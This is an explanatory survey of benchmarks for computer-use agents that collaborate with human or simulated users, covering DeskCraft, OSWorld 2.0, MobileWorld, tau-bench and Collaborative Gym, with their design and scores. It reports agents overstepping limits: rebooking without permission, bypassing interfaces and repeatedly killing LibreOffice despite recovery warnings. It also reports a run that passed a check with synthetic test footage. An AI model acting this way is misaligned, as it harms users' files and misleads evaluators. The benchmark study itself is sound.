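# Benchmarks for computer-use agents that work with a human user

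## What these benchmarks test and how they differ from autonomous ones

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Researchers compare these agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks test autonomous runs, in which the agent gets one instruction at the start and no further human input. A smaller and newer group tests collaborative runs, in which a person can give the agent information, correct it, approve its actions, interrupt it or take over before the task ends. A language model or script, called a user simulator, usually plays this person because free conversation with live people is hard to reproduce from one test to the next.

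### The agent's loop and the benchmark around it

A computer-use agent works in a loop. It receives a screenshot and the current instruction, a model chooses the next action, software carries out that action on the desktop, and the next screenshot shows the result. In *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a desktop benchmark with a simulated user, the possible actions are clicks, keystrokes, scrolls and three signals. DONE and FAIL end the run, while ASK sends the user a question and lets the run continue. The run also ends when the agent uses up its step budget, the maximum number of times it can go through the loop.

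The agent sees only screenshots, and the screen can change while the model is deciding what to do. *OSWorld 2.0* (Mengqi Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes a hotel-booking task in which a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The agent finds the close button in the screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the button has moved.

A benchmark built around this loop has three parts. The environment is the computer the agent works on, usually a virtual machine that evaluators can reset to the same starting state. The task is an instruction and that starting state. The check determines whether the agent succeeded. Most desktop benchmarks use a final-state check, which is a program that inspects the files and application state at the end.

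OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) is the usual example of an autonomous benchmark. It has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop with everyday programs such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and Chrome, and it marks each one pass or fail by checking the computer's final state. The tasks are short. The median task takes a person about two minutes, and an agent takes about 30 steps per task. Agents now pass most of them. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a vendor's copy of the OSWorld team's table, listed the top agent at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, at 86.0%.

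A final-state check shows little about how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) broke more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models aligned with human judgments to mark each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. In an autonomous benchmark, the missing detail mainly makes failures harder to diagnose. When a user is involved, the check also misses part of what is being measured, because an agent that asks the user for the right date and one that happens to guess it leave identical files.

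### What a single instruction leaves out

People rarely state every preference when they make a request. Someone who asks for "the cheapest flight" may also care about the cabin, the airport or the length of the layover. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tool-calling agents without a graphical interface, gives the example of a customer who wants to move an airline booking to the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, the agent kept the original business cabin and changed the reservation without permission. When it could consult the customer, it asked which cabin to book, was told economy, and got approval before making the change.

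Goals can also change during a task. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent processes purchase orders while a message in the team chat overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and vendor limits again. Yuan and colleagues found agents treating such messages as irrelevant and continuing with their existing plans.

Only the user may authorise some actions, such as a payment or anything that needs the user's own credentials. Google built computer control into its Gemini 3.5 Flash model with an optional safeguard that requires user confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. An autonomous benchmark has no user to give that confirmation, so an agent that waits for it fails a task it would have passed by going ahead.

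Even with better prompts, a different kind of benchmark is still needed. A longer prompt can state preferences such as cabin class, but it can't include a budget cut that hasn't happened yet. And a prompt that permits every action in advance removes the protection that confirmation was supposed to provide.

### Clarification, feedback and control

Wu and colleagues sort human input by what it acts on. Clarification concerns missing or ambiguous information, feedback concerns the agent's output, and control concerns whether or how an action goes ahead. Their experiments use tool calls, but the distinction carries over to a desktop without trouble. Take an agent that fills in an expense claim:

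- Clarification: the hotel receipt and the bank charge show different amounts, and the agent asks the user which one to claim.
- Feedback: the user looks over the draft form, sees a taxi fare under the wrong account code, and tells the agent to move it.
- Control: the agent stops before the Submit button until the user approves, or the user takes the mouse and submits the claim personally.

Either the user or the agent can start any of these exchanges. The user might volunteer the correct amount before the agent has noticed a conflict, and the agent might ask the user to review the draft. Some real messages fit more than one kind. For example, "stop, that's last year's form" is both feedback and control. Separating the kinds is still useful in an experiment, because researchers can remove one kind of input and see how the agent performs without it.

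How much authority the person holds is a separate setting. Wu and colleagues take it from the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and colleagues published in 2025 and which has five levels:

- A1, full automation: the agent does the task with no human involvement.
- A2, minimal human input: the agent runs on its own and requests input only at key points.
- A3, equal partnership: person and agent work back and forth.
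- A4, agent-assisted: the person leads and contributes substantially, and the agent assists.
- A5, human-driven: the task depends on the person throughout, with the agent on call.

Wu and colleagues implement each level as a policy that fixes the agent's prompt, the kinds of input available, the conditions that trigger them, and the decisions the person may make. In the airline example, the customer in A4 volunteered details before the agent asked for them. A4 also succeeded, but it took 50% more turns than A3.

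Wu and colleagues tested only three of the scale's five levels: A1, A3 and A4. In their comparison across levels, A4 consisted only of the simulated user sending one prepared message at a fixed turn. A person leading the work would do much more, so the A4 results are better read as the effect of volunteering information early.

The underlying question of who should act next is decades older than language-model agents. In 1999, Eric Horvitz and, separately, James Allen and colleagues wrote about mixed-initiative interaction, in which a person and a program each take the lead when they are better placed to do so. Horvitz treated the program's choice as a decision under uncertainty. If the program isn't sure what the user wants, it should weigh the expected value of acting against that of asking or doing nothing. Wang and colleagues cite both works for the principle that an agent should draw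 out missing information rather than rely on assumptions. Wu and colleagues draw on a related field, the study of how people work with automation. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues divided that work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a person can step in at any of those stages.

### OSWorld 2.0

The successor to OSWorld, released by Yuan and colleagues in June 2026, includes a user but is otherwise mostly autonomous. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times the median in OSWorld. The team runs its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, to keep conditions stable.

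The expense claim above is partly based on one of these tasks. In the full version, the agent reads a reimbursement guide, uses an old-fashioned claims portal, matches receipts in a mailbox against bank charges, and recovers employee details from an earlier report. A new email changes the situation partway through. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user. It answers when the agent asks, using only facts that the task designers supplied, so the benchmark tests clarification but not feedback or control. Clarification is a small part of the benchmark, with six of the 108 tasks labeled "proactive interaction" because the agent should ask the user. Ten are labeled "dynamic environment" because emails or chat messages change the task during the run.

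The benchmark has two scores, which can differ widely. Full completion, as Epoch AI defines it for its chart of the benchmark, is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that the agent satisfies per task. An average task has about 27 weighted checkpoints, so an agent that missed just one in every task could have a partial score in the nineties and a full-completion score of zero. Programs check most of the final state, and language-model judges contribute 11.53% of the total score.

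In June the best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 with maximum reasoning effort and several actions per turn, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. By late October 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 44.33% full completion on *Computer Use*, a leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark as a research and data partner. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, includes figures that developers report for their own models, such as OpenAI's 72.6% partial score for GPT-6 Astra.

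| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI, maximum effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel AI, another row with the same settings |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel AI, maximum effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, with its own control software |
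| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset of tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not listed | 69.2% | Google, offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's authors, June 2026 |

According to these figures, the best agents now finish between three and four and a half tasks in ten, up from two in June, but the rows don't support a ranking. Snorkel AI gives no reason for the 13-point difference between its two full-completion figures for Claude Opus 5, which is larger than the gap between the three leading models' best figures. Comparison is also difficult because, according to Steel.dev, the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in both tasks and grading, and OpenAI and Google report only on a subset of the August release.

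In late November, Steel.dev's list did not include two newer models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

### Guessing instead of asking

The result in OSWorld 2.0 most relevant to collaboration is Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that agents "guess rather than ask the user" when they lack information. In one task, the agent fills in an application for a US exchange-visitor visa, but some of the financial evidence is missing. The agent can message the user throughout, but in the weaker runs it submitted the form incomplete.

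Agents that hit an obstacle often bypassed the visible interface. This happened in about a third of tasks across 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one case, the agent repeatedly killed LibreOffice and ignored the document-recovery warnings, where a careful assistant would have checked with the document's owner.

This claim rests mainly on the researchers' reading of individual runs, and the scores alone would not establish it. On the tasks labeled "proactive interaction", Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.0%, slightly above its average of about 49% for the whole benchmark, while GPT-5.5 had 43.1% against an average of 49.5%. There are only six such tasks, and the scores cover entire tasks, which consist mostly of other work, so they don't measure how often an agent asked when it should have.

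Wang and colleagues tested 18 agents on a desktop benchmark with 152 interactive tasks and also found that agents rarely seek clarification on their own initiative. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies. The leaderboards do not report separate results for tasks that require the agent to ask a question, so they do not show whether Claude Opus 5 doubled the June completion rate by asking more often or by improving in other ways.

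### The main collaborative benchmarks

Other benchmarks let the simulated user do more than answer questions, and several do this by dropping the graphical interface. τ-bench, from Yao and colleagues, has a simulated customer talk to an agent that must follow a company's service rules. Its successor, τ²-bench, also lets the customer act on the shared system, and Collaborative Gym lets the person and the agent work without taking turns. Among benchmarks with a graphical interface, MobileWorld adds a simulated user to phone tasks, and TheAgentCompany gives the agent simulated coworkers in a fictional firm. Wang and colleagues compare their own benchmark with several of these, as do Wu and colleagues.

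| Benchmark | Interface | Who plays the person | What the person can do | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeskCraft | Ubuntu desktop | Language model with prepared messages | Answer questions, interrupt, correct finished work | Final desktop state, pass or fail |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop and websites | Language model with fixed knowledge | Answer questions | Checkpoints on the final state, full and partial |
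| MobileWorld | Phone | User simulator | Answer questions | Final state |
| TheAgentCompany | Company websites | Simulated coworkers | Exchange messages with the agent | Checkpoints |
| τ-bench | None, tool calls only | Language model | Make requests, answer questions | Final database state |
| τ²-bench | None, tool calls only | Language model | Converse and act on the shared system | Task outcome and process measures |
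| Collaborative Gym | None, tool calls only | Language model or live participants | Send messages and act at any time | Task outcome and process measures |
| HAS-Bench | None, tool calls only | Language model | Clarify, give feedback, exercise control | Task outcome, safety and process measures |

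## Writing a desktop task that needs the person

To test collaboration, a task writer has to leave something out of the first instruction and supply it later, following the same rule for every agent. Wang and colleagues designed DeskCraft, released in June 2026, to address this problem. Of its 538 tasks, 386 are standard, meaning the agent gets the whole request at the start, and 152 are interactive. The tasks run on an Ubuntu desktop with software from OSWorld. Besides using office programs, agents edit images in GIMP, draw in Inkscape, cut video in Kdenlive, clean up audio in Audacity and set up 3D scenes in Blender.

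### The parts of a task

Wang and colleagues define a task as

τ = (s₀, u₀, Φ, E, R)

- s₀ is the initial state of the desktop, with the right files in place and usually a program open.
- u₀ is the user's first instruction.
- Φ = (φ₁, …, φ_K) is a list of phases. Each phase φ_k = (u_k, g_k) pairs a later user message u_k with a trigger g_k, a condition that stays at 0 until a certain event in the run sets it to 1.
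- E is the environment, the live virtual machine that responds to clicks and keystrokes.
- R is the evaluation function. It inspects the final state s_T and returns 0 or 1.

A standard task has no phases (K = 0). The 152 interactive tasks contain 403 user messages, an average of about 2.7 each. When a trigger fires, its message becomes the agent's active instruction, and the agent continues from whatever is on the screen.

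Of the agent's three signals, FAIL still ends the run in an interactive task, but ASK and DONE can now set off a trigger. If a phase is waiting for DONE, the user replies and the agent goes back to work instead of stopping.

Wang and colleagues sort the standard tasks into three levels of difficulty. An L1 task is a single operation, such as changing a font size. An L2 task combines two to four operations that depend on each other. An L3 task is a whole piece of work with many subtasks, such as turning three clips into a finished video with transitions. All the interactive tasks come from L2 and L3 workflows, so comparisons between interactive and standard scores need to account for difficulty.

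### Three triggers

The agent_ask trigger fires when the agent sends a question. In one published example, the agent opens a product photo in GIMP, and the user wants the agent to "make an annotated camera explainer" but gives no further details. If the agent asks, it learns that the user wants labels on the lens, grip and mode dial, plus a semi-transparent bar for a footer note.

The step_count trigger interrupts the agent after a fixed number of steps, whatever the agent is doing. In an Inkscape task, the agent is five steps into editing a poster when the user decides to make the page square and change the footer text.

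The agent_done trigger fires when the agent declares that it has finished. The user can then correct the work or ask for more. Both examples end this way. In the GIMP example, the user asks for two files with exact paths and layer names.

A task can combine the triggers in any order. Counting steps makes the timing reproducible, but agents may be at different points in the work when the trigger fires. In one published Kdenlive run, the interruption came at step 3, when the agent was still searching for the program in the application launcher. The agent hadn't started editing, so the user's change of mind was effectively a new first instruction.

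The triggers cover clarification and feedback well, but they barely cover control. On their project page, Wang and colleagues list approval of risky operations as a use for agent_ask, but none of their six labels for interactive tasks is for approvals, and the simulated user can't take over the mouse.

### How the simulator delivers a message

Kimi-K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, plays the user for every agent. Its prompt contains the scenario, a persona with a level of expertise and a communication style, the goals of the current and next phases, the agent's latest reply and the current screenshot. The model puts the scripted request into natural words and may not add other requests. If the agent asks something the script doesn't cover, the model answers briefly and the task stays in the same phase.

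The control software then inserts the message into the agent's next prompt. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt for the Kimi agent that marks a new message as the highest-priority update and keeps earlier messages as standing requirements until a newer one overrides them. An agent can hardly miss an interruption delivered this way, but in OSWorld 2.0 agents have to notice changed instructions in an email or team chat.

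When the agent says DONE or reaches the set number of steps, the software moves to the next phase and gives the agent the next request, even if the previous phase is unfinished. The simulator judges from the screenshot whether the earlier phase was complete, but that judgment doesn't affect the score. Without this rule for moving on, an agent stuck on its first request might get the same reminder until its steps ran out, and the later requests would go untested. The published simulator prompt has a conflicting rule that tells the simulated user to stay in an unfinished phase and repeat the request. Both the main text and the implementation notes describe moving on, so that is probably what happened in the experiments.

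In this design, the task writer decides on the corrections before any agent has run, so they can't respond to a particular agent's mistakes. A real client who noticed a missing clip would mention it, but the simulated client goes on to the scripted change of title. How well simulated users stand in for people is a wider problem, but this limitation comes from the script, so a better language model wouldn't remove it.

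Some phases start only when the agent asks a question. According to Wang and colleagues, the software checks only the current phase's trigger after each turn, so an agent that never asks doesn't get that phase's message or any later one. When it says DONE, the run ends, because the current trigger is a question. In the GIMP example, such an agent would never learn which files to export or what to call the layers, so it couldn't pass even if it had guessed all the labels correctly.

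### An invented task, scored three ways

Suppose a museum wants a teaser video. The agent starts in Kdenlive with a folder containing three clips, named harbour, workshop and opening, and two versions of the museum's logo, one blue and one white. The instruction is to join the clips, starting with the harbour, and finish on the logo. The task has three phases:

- Clarification, on agent_ask: the user wants the white logo.
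- Interruption, on step_count at 20 steps: the teaser is now for phones, so the video must be vertical, 1080 × 1920 pixels.
- Correction, on agent_done: the workshop clip should come first after all, and the agent should save the project and render the video under given names.

The evaluation function opens the saved project and the rendered file. It returns 1 only if the format is vertical, the workshop clip comes first, the white logo comes last and both files are in the right place.

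Agent A picks the blue logo without asking. It makes a tidy horizontal teaser and says DONE, which ends the run because it hasn't asked the question that the clarification phase requires. Agent B asks about the logo, changes the format when told to and moves the workshop clip to the front. But while importing the logo, it clicks one row too high in the file list and gets the blue one. Agent C does the same as B but clicks the right row.

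| Agent | Asked about the logo | Vertical format | Workshop clip first | White logo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |

A and B get the same score, although B did everything right as a collaborator and only needs better aim. A developer who saw only the scores might train both to ask more questions, which would not help B.

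Weighted checkpoints like those in *OSWorld 2.0* would give B most of the credit but wouldn't show that B asked. To show that, the evaluators would have to count ASK signals or report which phases each agent reached.

### What the final-state check can verify

Wang and colleagues wrote more than 300 evaluator functions, most of which read the program's own files. For Kdenlive, the check parses the project file to find the imported clips, their positions, the transitions and the video format, and can also read the resolution and codec of the rendered video. For Blender, the check runs the program in the background with a script that lists the scene's contents. For audio, the functions measure loudness over time to confirm a silent gap or a fade.

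None of this requires a person or a model to judge the result. Wang and colleagues rejected tasks that depended on visual judgment, and where appearance mattered, they used properties that a program can check, such as canvas size or layer names. This makes the scores repeatable, but a deliverable can satisfy every rule and still disappoint the user.

In the Kdenlive run with the early interruption, for example, the user first asked for a horizontal product teaser with a title card, made from a particular clip, and then changed the format to vertical. The agent couldn't find Kdenlive, so it installed it from the terminal. It wrote its own vertical video profile, generated a synthetic test video with a command-line tool, loaded its temporary files into the editor and assembled a minimal project with a title. After 133 steps it had a video with the right dimensions in the right place, and the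 run scored 1.0.

Wang and colleagues call this a convincing success because the agent reorganised its work around the new request. They also describe the content as intentionally lightweight. A user who had asked for a product teaser would probably question why it contained test footage.

### The June 2026 results

Wang and colleagues tested 18 agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 31.6% of the standard tasks and 27.6% of the interactive ones, while Kimi-K2.6 passed 33.8% and 25.7%. GPT-5.4 passed only three more of the 152 interactive tasks than Kimi-K2.6, which is weak evidence about which is the better collaborator.

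Smaller models trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces did far worse when tasks involved a user. EvoCUA-32B scored 11.4% on standard tasks and 0.7% on interactive ones, while OpenCUA-32B scored 9.6% and 0%.

These scores are dated. GPT-5.4 was already behind OpenAI's newest model in June, when OSWorld 2.0 was testing GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has released newer models since. The 18 agents include no Claude or Gemini model. Nobody appears to have published DeskCraft scores for newer systems, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as the limit of what current agents can do.

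#### By type of interaction

Each interactive task has one main label. Progressive refinement, in which the user adds requirements in stages, is the largest group, with 50 tasks. Another 32 need clarification, 25 involve a changed requirement, 21 involve an interruption, 17 involve a correction, and 7 are longer workflows delivered in stages.

GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6 both did best on corrections, worse on interruptions and worst on clarification. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between corrections and interruptions to the amount of replanning. A correction usually specifies one edit, while after an interruption the agent has to work out which parts of its existing plan still hold. There are only 17 correction tasks, so each one changes that group's score by about six points.

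On clarification, they conclude that agents commit too early to an initial guess. When a task includes a clarification phase, the software gives the Kimi agent a tool for contacting the user, with directions to use it if the instruction is ambiguous or missing details. So not knowing that a user was available is unlikely to explain the agent's low score.

The success rate alone doesn't show how often agents failed to ask, because some may have asked and then failed the editing, as agent B did. An agent that doesn't ask may also miss the later phases, so that one omission lowers the score on a clarification task more than one bad edit does on a correction task.

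#### By application

| Application | GPT-5.4 standard | GPT-5.4 interactive | Kimi-K2.6 standard | Kimi-K2.6 interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 50.0% | 81.8% | 8.3% | 54.5% |
| Calc | 22.2% | 0% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Impress | 6.9% | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Chrome | 30.3% | 0% | 28.0% | 7.1% |
| VS Code | 50.0% | 25.0% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| GIMP | 17.4% | 0% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Inkscape | 50.0% | 0% | 65.4% | 28.6% |
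| Kdenlive | 27.9% | 0% | 27.9% | 0% |
| Audacity | 32.3% | 20.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Blender | 54.1% | 0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Web interface building | 10.0% | 22.2% | 18.5% | 33.3% |
| Several applications | 30.2% | 48.0% | 25.6% | 44.0% |
| Operating system | 32.3% | 73.3% | 41.4% | 60.0% |

The results behind the two averages vary widely by application. For Writer, the operating system and work across several applications, both models did much better on the interactive tasks than on the standard ones. None of the 18 agents passed any of the 31 interactive tasks in Calc, GIMP, Kdenlive and Blender.

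There are 20 interactive operating-system tasks, so every rate for them in this table should be a multiple of 5%. One is 73.3%, most likely because some runs are missing from the count. The table also shows zeros for Kdenlive, even though a published run passed. That run presumably came from a separate trial.

Blender is the strangest case. Kimi-K2.6 passed 40% of the L3 Blender tasks in the standard set but none of the eight interactive ones. If the interactive tasks were no harder and the attempts were independent, it would fail all eight less than 2% of the time. Adding a user may make 3D work that much harder, or the selected workflows may be unusually difficult. Some checks could also be faulty. Wang and colleagues had a language model write the evaluator functions, then had people and a model review the code, but they don't describe people completing every task to confirm that the checks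 accept good work.

### Does the user make the task harder?

The two sets contain different tasks, so the difference between a model's scores on them, four percentage points for GPT-5.4 and eight for Kimi-K2.6, doesn't measure how much interaction lowers performance.

The most obvious difference between the standard and interactive tasks is difficulty. About a third of the standard tasks are L1, the easiest level, and none of the interactive tasks are. GPT-5.4 passed 40.7% of the 147 standard tasks at L2 and 9.5% of the 113 at L3, or about 27% of the two levels combined. That is almost the same as its interactive score of 27.6%, so excluding the easy tasks is enough to remove the gap between this model's standard and interactive scores.

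The same calculation for Kimi-K2.6 gives about 33%, so a gap of seven points remains. The step budget may explain part of the gap. The model's interactive score comes from runs limited to 100 steps, while its standard runs in GIMP averaged well over 100 steps at the two harder levels. It completed 13 more tasks when allowed to continue past 100 steps.

These corrections are rough because Wang and colleagues don't break the interactive tasks down by level. If most of those tasks came from L3, a score of 27.6% would mean that GPT-5.4 did better with a user than without one.

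The standard and interactive sets also differ in their mix of applications. The five creative programs account for 41% of the standard tasks but only 20% of the interactive ones. Both models did well with a user on Writer, operating system and multi-application tasks, which make up 25% of the standard set and 37% of the interactive set.

GPT-5.4's four-point gap could also be due to chance, since its standard error with this many tasks is about 4.3 points. Some models scored higher on the interactive tasks. Kimi-K2.5, for example, scored 20.3% on standard tasks and 24.0% on interactive ones. The simulated user was also Kimi-K2.5, which may have helped it on the interactive tasks.

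A better test would run each workflow twice with the same final check. One version would put the user's final requirements in the opening instruction, and the other would give them in phases. Any difference in the scores would come from the timing of the information and the need to ask for it. In HAS-Bench, Wu and colleagues do something similar for tool-calling agents by changing the person's role while keeping the tasks the same.

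### Repeated runs

Wang and colleagues also ran Kimi-K2.6 up to six times on a subset of the tasks. They reported pass@k, the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in k runs, and pass^k, the share that it passes in all k runs.

Pass@k rose from 27.0% for one run to 38.8% for six on the interactive subset, and from 28.7% to 45.6% on the standard subset. Pass^k fell as the number of runs increased, and Wang and colleagues conclude from this that agents often solve a workflow in some runs but not others.

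Most failures also weren't bad luck. If every interactive task had the same 27% chance of success in each run, about 85% of them would pass at least once in six runs. Only 38.8% did, so the agent failed about six in ten tasks in all six runs. On the tasks it solved at least once, it succeeded in roughly 70% of runs, assuming the single-run figure is an average over the same six. The equivalent for standard tasks is about 63%, so on this subset at least, there is no sign that a simulated user made the agent less consistent.

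Someone who uses such an agent at work can reasonably retry a task that the agent usually completes, but retrying is a waste of time for the majority of tasks, which the agent never completes.

### MobileWorld's phone tasks

A simpler way to make a task need the user is to write a complete instruction and then delete part of it. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for 45 of the 201 Android phone tasks in *MobileWorld*. In one, the agent must email "Hello" to Kevin, but the annotators removed his address from the instruction and checked that it wasn't anywhere on the phone. GPT-4.1 plays the user and has the missing address. It answers relevant questions and politely refuses others.

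In DeskCraft's terms, agent_ask is the only trigger here, so the user never interrupts or comments on finished work. But a failure to ask is much easier to recognize. Asked to check the driving distance to Tianjin "from my hometown", one agent entered Shanghai as the starting point without asking where the user came from.

Kong and colleagues also counted the questions, which gives the direct evidence missing from DeskCraft's published results. They paired each general-purpose model with a smaller one that locates the right spot on the screen.

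| Model | Interface-only tasks passed | Clarification tasks passed | Questions per clarification task | Interaction quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 62.2% | 1.11 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 37.8% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 24.4% | 0.36 | 0.19 |

Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro was slightly the best at operating the phone on its own but by far the worst at tasks that needed the user. Every clarification task was supposed to require at least one question, but Gemini asked roughly one question per three tasks. This is good evidence that asking questions is a separate skill from operating an interface, at least for models from late 2025.

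The last column reflects both whether the agent succeeds and how few questions it asks. For each clarification task, the agent gets 1 divided by the number of questions it asked if it succeeds, and 0 if it fails or never asks. Kong and colleagues add up these scores and divide by the number of clarification tasks plus the number of other tasks on which the agent asked an unnecessary question. An agent that succeeds after two questions gets half a point, even if both were sensible.

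The interaction measure catches lucky guesses. Qwen3-VL-32B passed three of the 45 clarification tasks (6.7%) with an average of 0.00 questions, so either it guessed the missing details or those tasks were possible without them. A final-state check counts all three as successes, while the interaction measure scores them 0. But the measure wouldn't distinguish the museum's agents A and B any better than DeskCraft does, because an agent that asks the right question and then clicks on the wrong file also scores 0.

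Scores on MobileWorld have risen quickly. The best overall result in the original paper was GPT-5's 51.7%. By July 2026, the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* claimed 82.1% for a model from Alibaba, which also produced MobileWorld. That figure doesn't show how the model did on the clarification tasks, of which Kong and colleagues now count 44 on their leaderboard. If it covers all 201 tasks, the model failed 36 and could have passed as few as eight of the 44 clarification tasks.

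## Simulated, live and recorded users

DeskCraft's simulated user follows a script, and MobileWorld's supplies a missing fact. Neither behaves much like a client who sees a draft, changes the brief and fixes a heading without mentioning it. Researchers can get closer to this behavior by giving a language model more freedom in playing the user, recruiting live people, or recording people at work and testing models on the recordings.

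| | Simulated user | Live user | Recorded user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing a new agent | Model calls | New sessions with people | Model calls, after an expensive collection |
| Repeatability | Good while the simulator model and its prompt stay fixed | Poor, because people differ and learn | Every model gets identical input |
| Realism | Invented goals, model-written reactions | Real reactions, sometimes to assigned tasks | Real reactions, often to real work |
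| Can the person respond to the agent under test? | Yes | Yes | No |

Live testing is expensive mainly because it takes so many sessions. Testing DeskCraft's 18 agents on its 152 interactive tasks would take 2,736. At half an hour each and $8 an hour, the rate Shao, Samuel and colleagues paid participants in *Collaborative Gym* (2024), wages would come to about $11,000. Recruiting enough people who know Blender or Kdenlive would be harder than covering their wages, and a person who has done a task with one agent would already know it when working with the next.

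### How a language model plays the user

When a language model plays the user, the task writer gives it instructions on how to behave and some facts or preferences that the agent can't see and has to learn through conversation. In τ-bench, for example, the model plays a customer with a request and some personal details. The customer can talk to the agent but has no access to the company's database, so the agent has to make every change to it.

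Collaborative Gym uses GPT-4o as its simulated user and gives it information that is hidden from the agent. In the travel-planning task, the user has a budget limit or a special request about accommodation. In the task of writing a related-work section, which surveys earlier studies, the user has three to nine hints about the section's subheadings, citations or style. In the task of analysing tables of data, the user has background knowledge about the subject and descriptions of the columns.

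Whenever something changes, GPT-4o receives the hidden information, the conversation so far and the current state of the work. It then chooses one of five actions: answer a question, offer feedback, do part of the task itself, do nothing or end the session. Unlike DeskCraft's script, the simulated researcher can therefore comment on a heading that a particular agent left out.

It also makes agents harder to compare. Two agents that write different drafts get different comments, so one may have an easier user than the other. If a later team replaces GPT-4o with a newer model as the simulator, the new scores won't be strictly comparable with the old ones, even if the tasks and checks are the same.

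### Letting the simulated user act

τ²-bench, which Barres and colleagues published in 2025, gives the simulated customer tools as well as information. In its telecom tasks, a customer has a problem with a phone. The agent can look up the account and change settings on the company's side, but only the customer can check the phone's status or turn off airplane mode. Both act on the same shared state, so when the customer follows the agent's advice and changes a setting, the connection may really come back. Researchers call this arrangement dual control.

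The tools also limit what the simulator can make up. If the agent asks whether the phone has a signal, the simulator can check the simulated phone and report what it finds. In τ-bench, the customer's answers depend entirely on the prompt and what the model makes up.

Dual control tests whether an agent can guide someone else through a step. Barres and colleagues also gave the agent both its own tools and the customer's, and it did considerably better than when it had to work through the customer. An agent that knows the right fix can still fail because it explains the fix badly or because the simulated customer misreads a good explanation.

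τ²-bench has no graphical interface, and the agent and customer take turns. A similar situation on a desktop would be a login that the user has to approve on their own phone before the agent can continue.

### Collaborative Gym's shared workspace

Collaborative Gym, by Shao and colleagues, lets a person and an agent act or send messages at any time in a shared workspace, instead of taking turns. Some parts of the workspace are private. In the travel task, only the agent can see its search results, but both can see and edit the itinerary.

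People notice changes on their screens, but an agent has to receive a notification. The software sends one in four situations:

- When someone changes a shared part of the workspace, everyone gets a notification.
- When someone changes a private part, only that party gets one.
- When someone sends a message, the recipients get it.
- When nothing has happened for a set time, everyone gets a notification.

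If the traveller rewrites day three of the itinerary while the agent is looking up hotels, the agent gets a notification. It can then adjust its search, ask about the change or carry on. Unlike a chatbot that must answer every message, it can also wait.

The agents in these experiments call tools such as a flight search or a code notebook, so the results don't cover clicking and reading screens. Other developers have since added computer-use environments to the framework.

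| Task | Simulated cases | How the simulated condition scores the work |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 102 | Average of the pass rates for common-sense rules and the traveller's constraints |
| Related-work section | 100 | GPT-4 applies a rubric for citations, coverage, structure and style |
| Tabular analysis | 110 | A grader compares the agent's hypothesis with a reference answer |

Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first works alone from the initial request. The second has the same design but can also send messages and wait. The third, which they call an agent with situational planning, first decides whether to act, send a message or wait, and then works out the details. They built each kind with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. These are all 2024 models, so their absolute scores are weak evidence of how well current agents perform.

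### Results with the simulated user

Collaborative Gym reports a delivery rate, which is how often the shared document contained anything at the end, and scores quality only for delivered work. The last column below combines the two by counting undelivered work as zero. Each cell gives the autonomous agent first and the agent with situational planning second.

| Task and model | Delivered | Quality if delivered | Quality, undelivered work as 0 |
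|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, GPT-4o | 87.3% / 73.5% | 0.591 / 0.667 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Travel, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% / 94.1% | 0.577 / 0.682 | 0.57 / 0.64 |
| Related work, GPT-4o | 96.0% / 97.0% | 0.583 / 0.658 | 0.56 / 0.64 |
| Related work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.0% / 90.0% | 0.617 / 0.736 | 0.60 / 0.66 |
| Tabular, GPT-4o | 99.1% / 89.1% | 0.408 / 0.434 | 0.40 / 0.39 |
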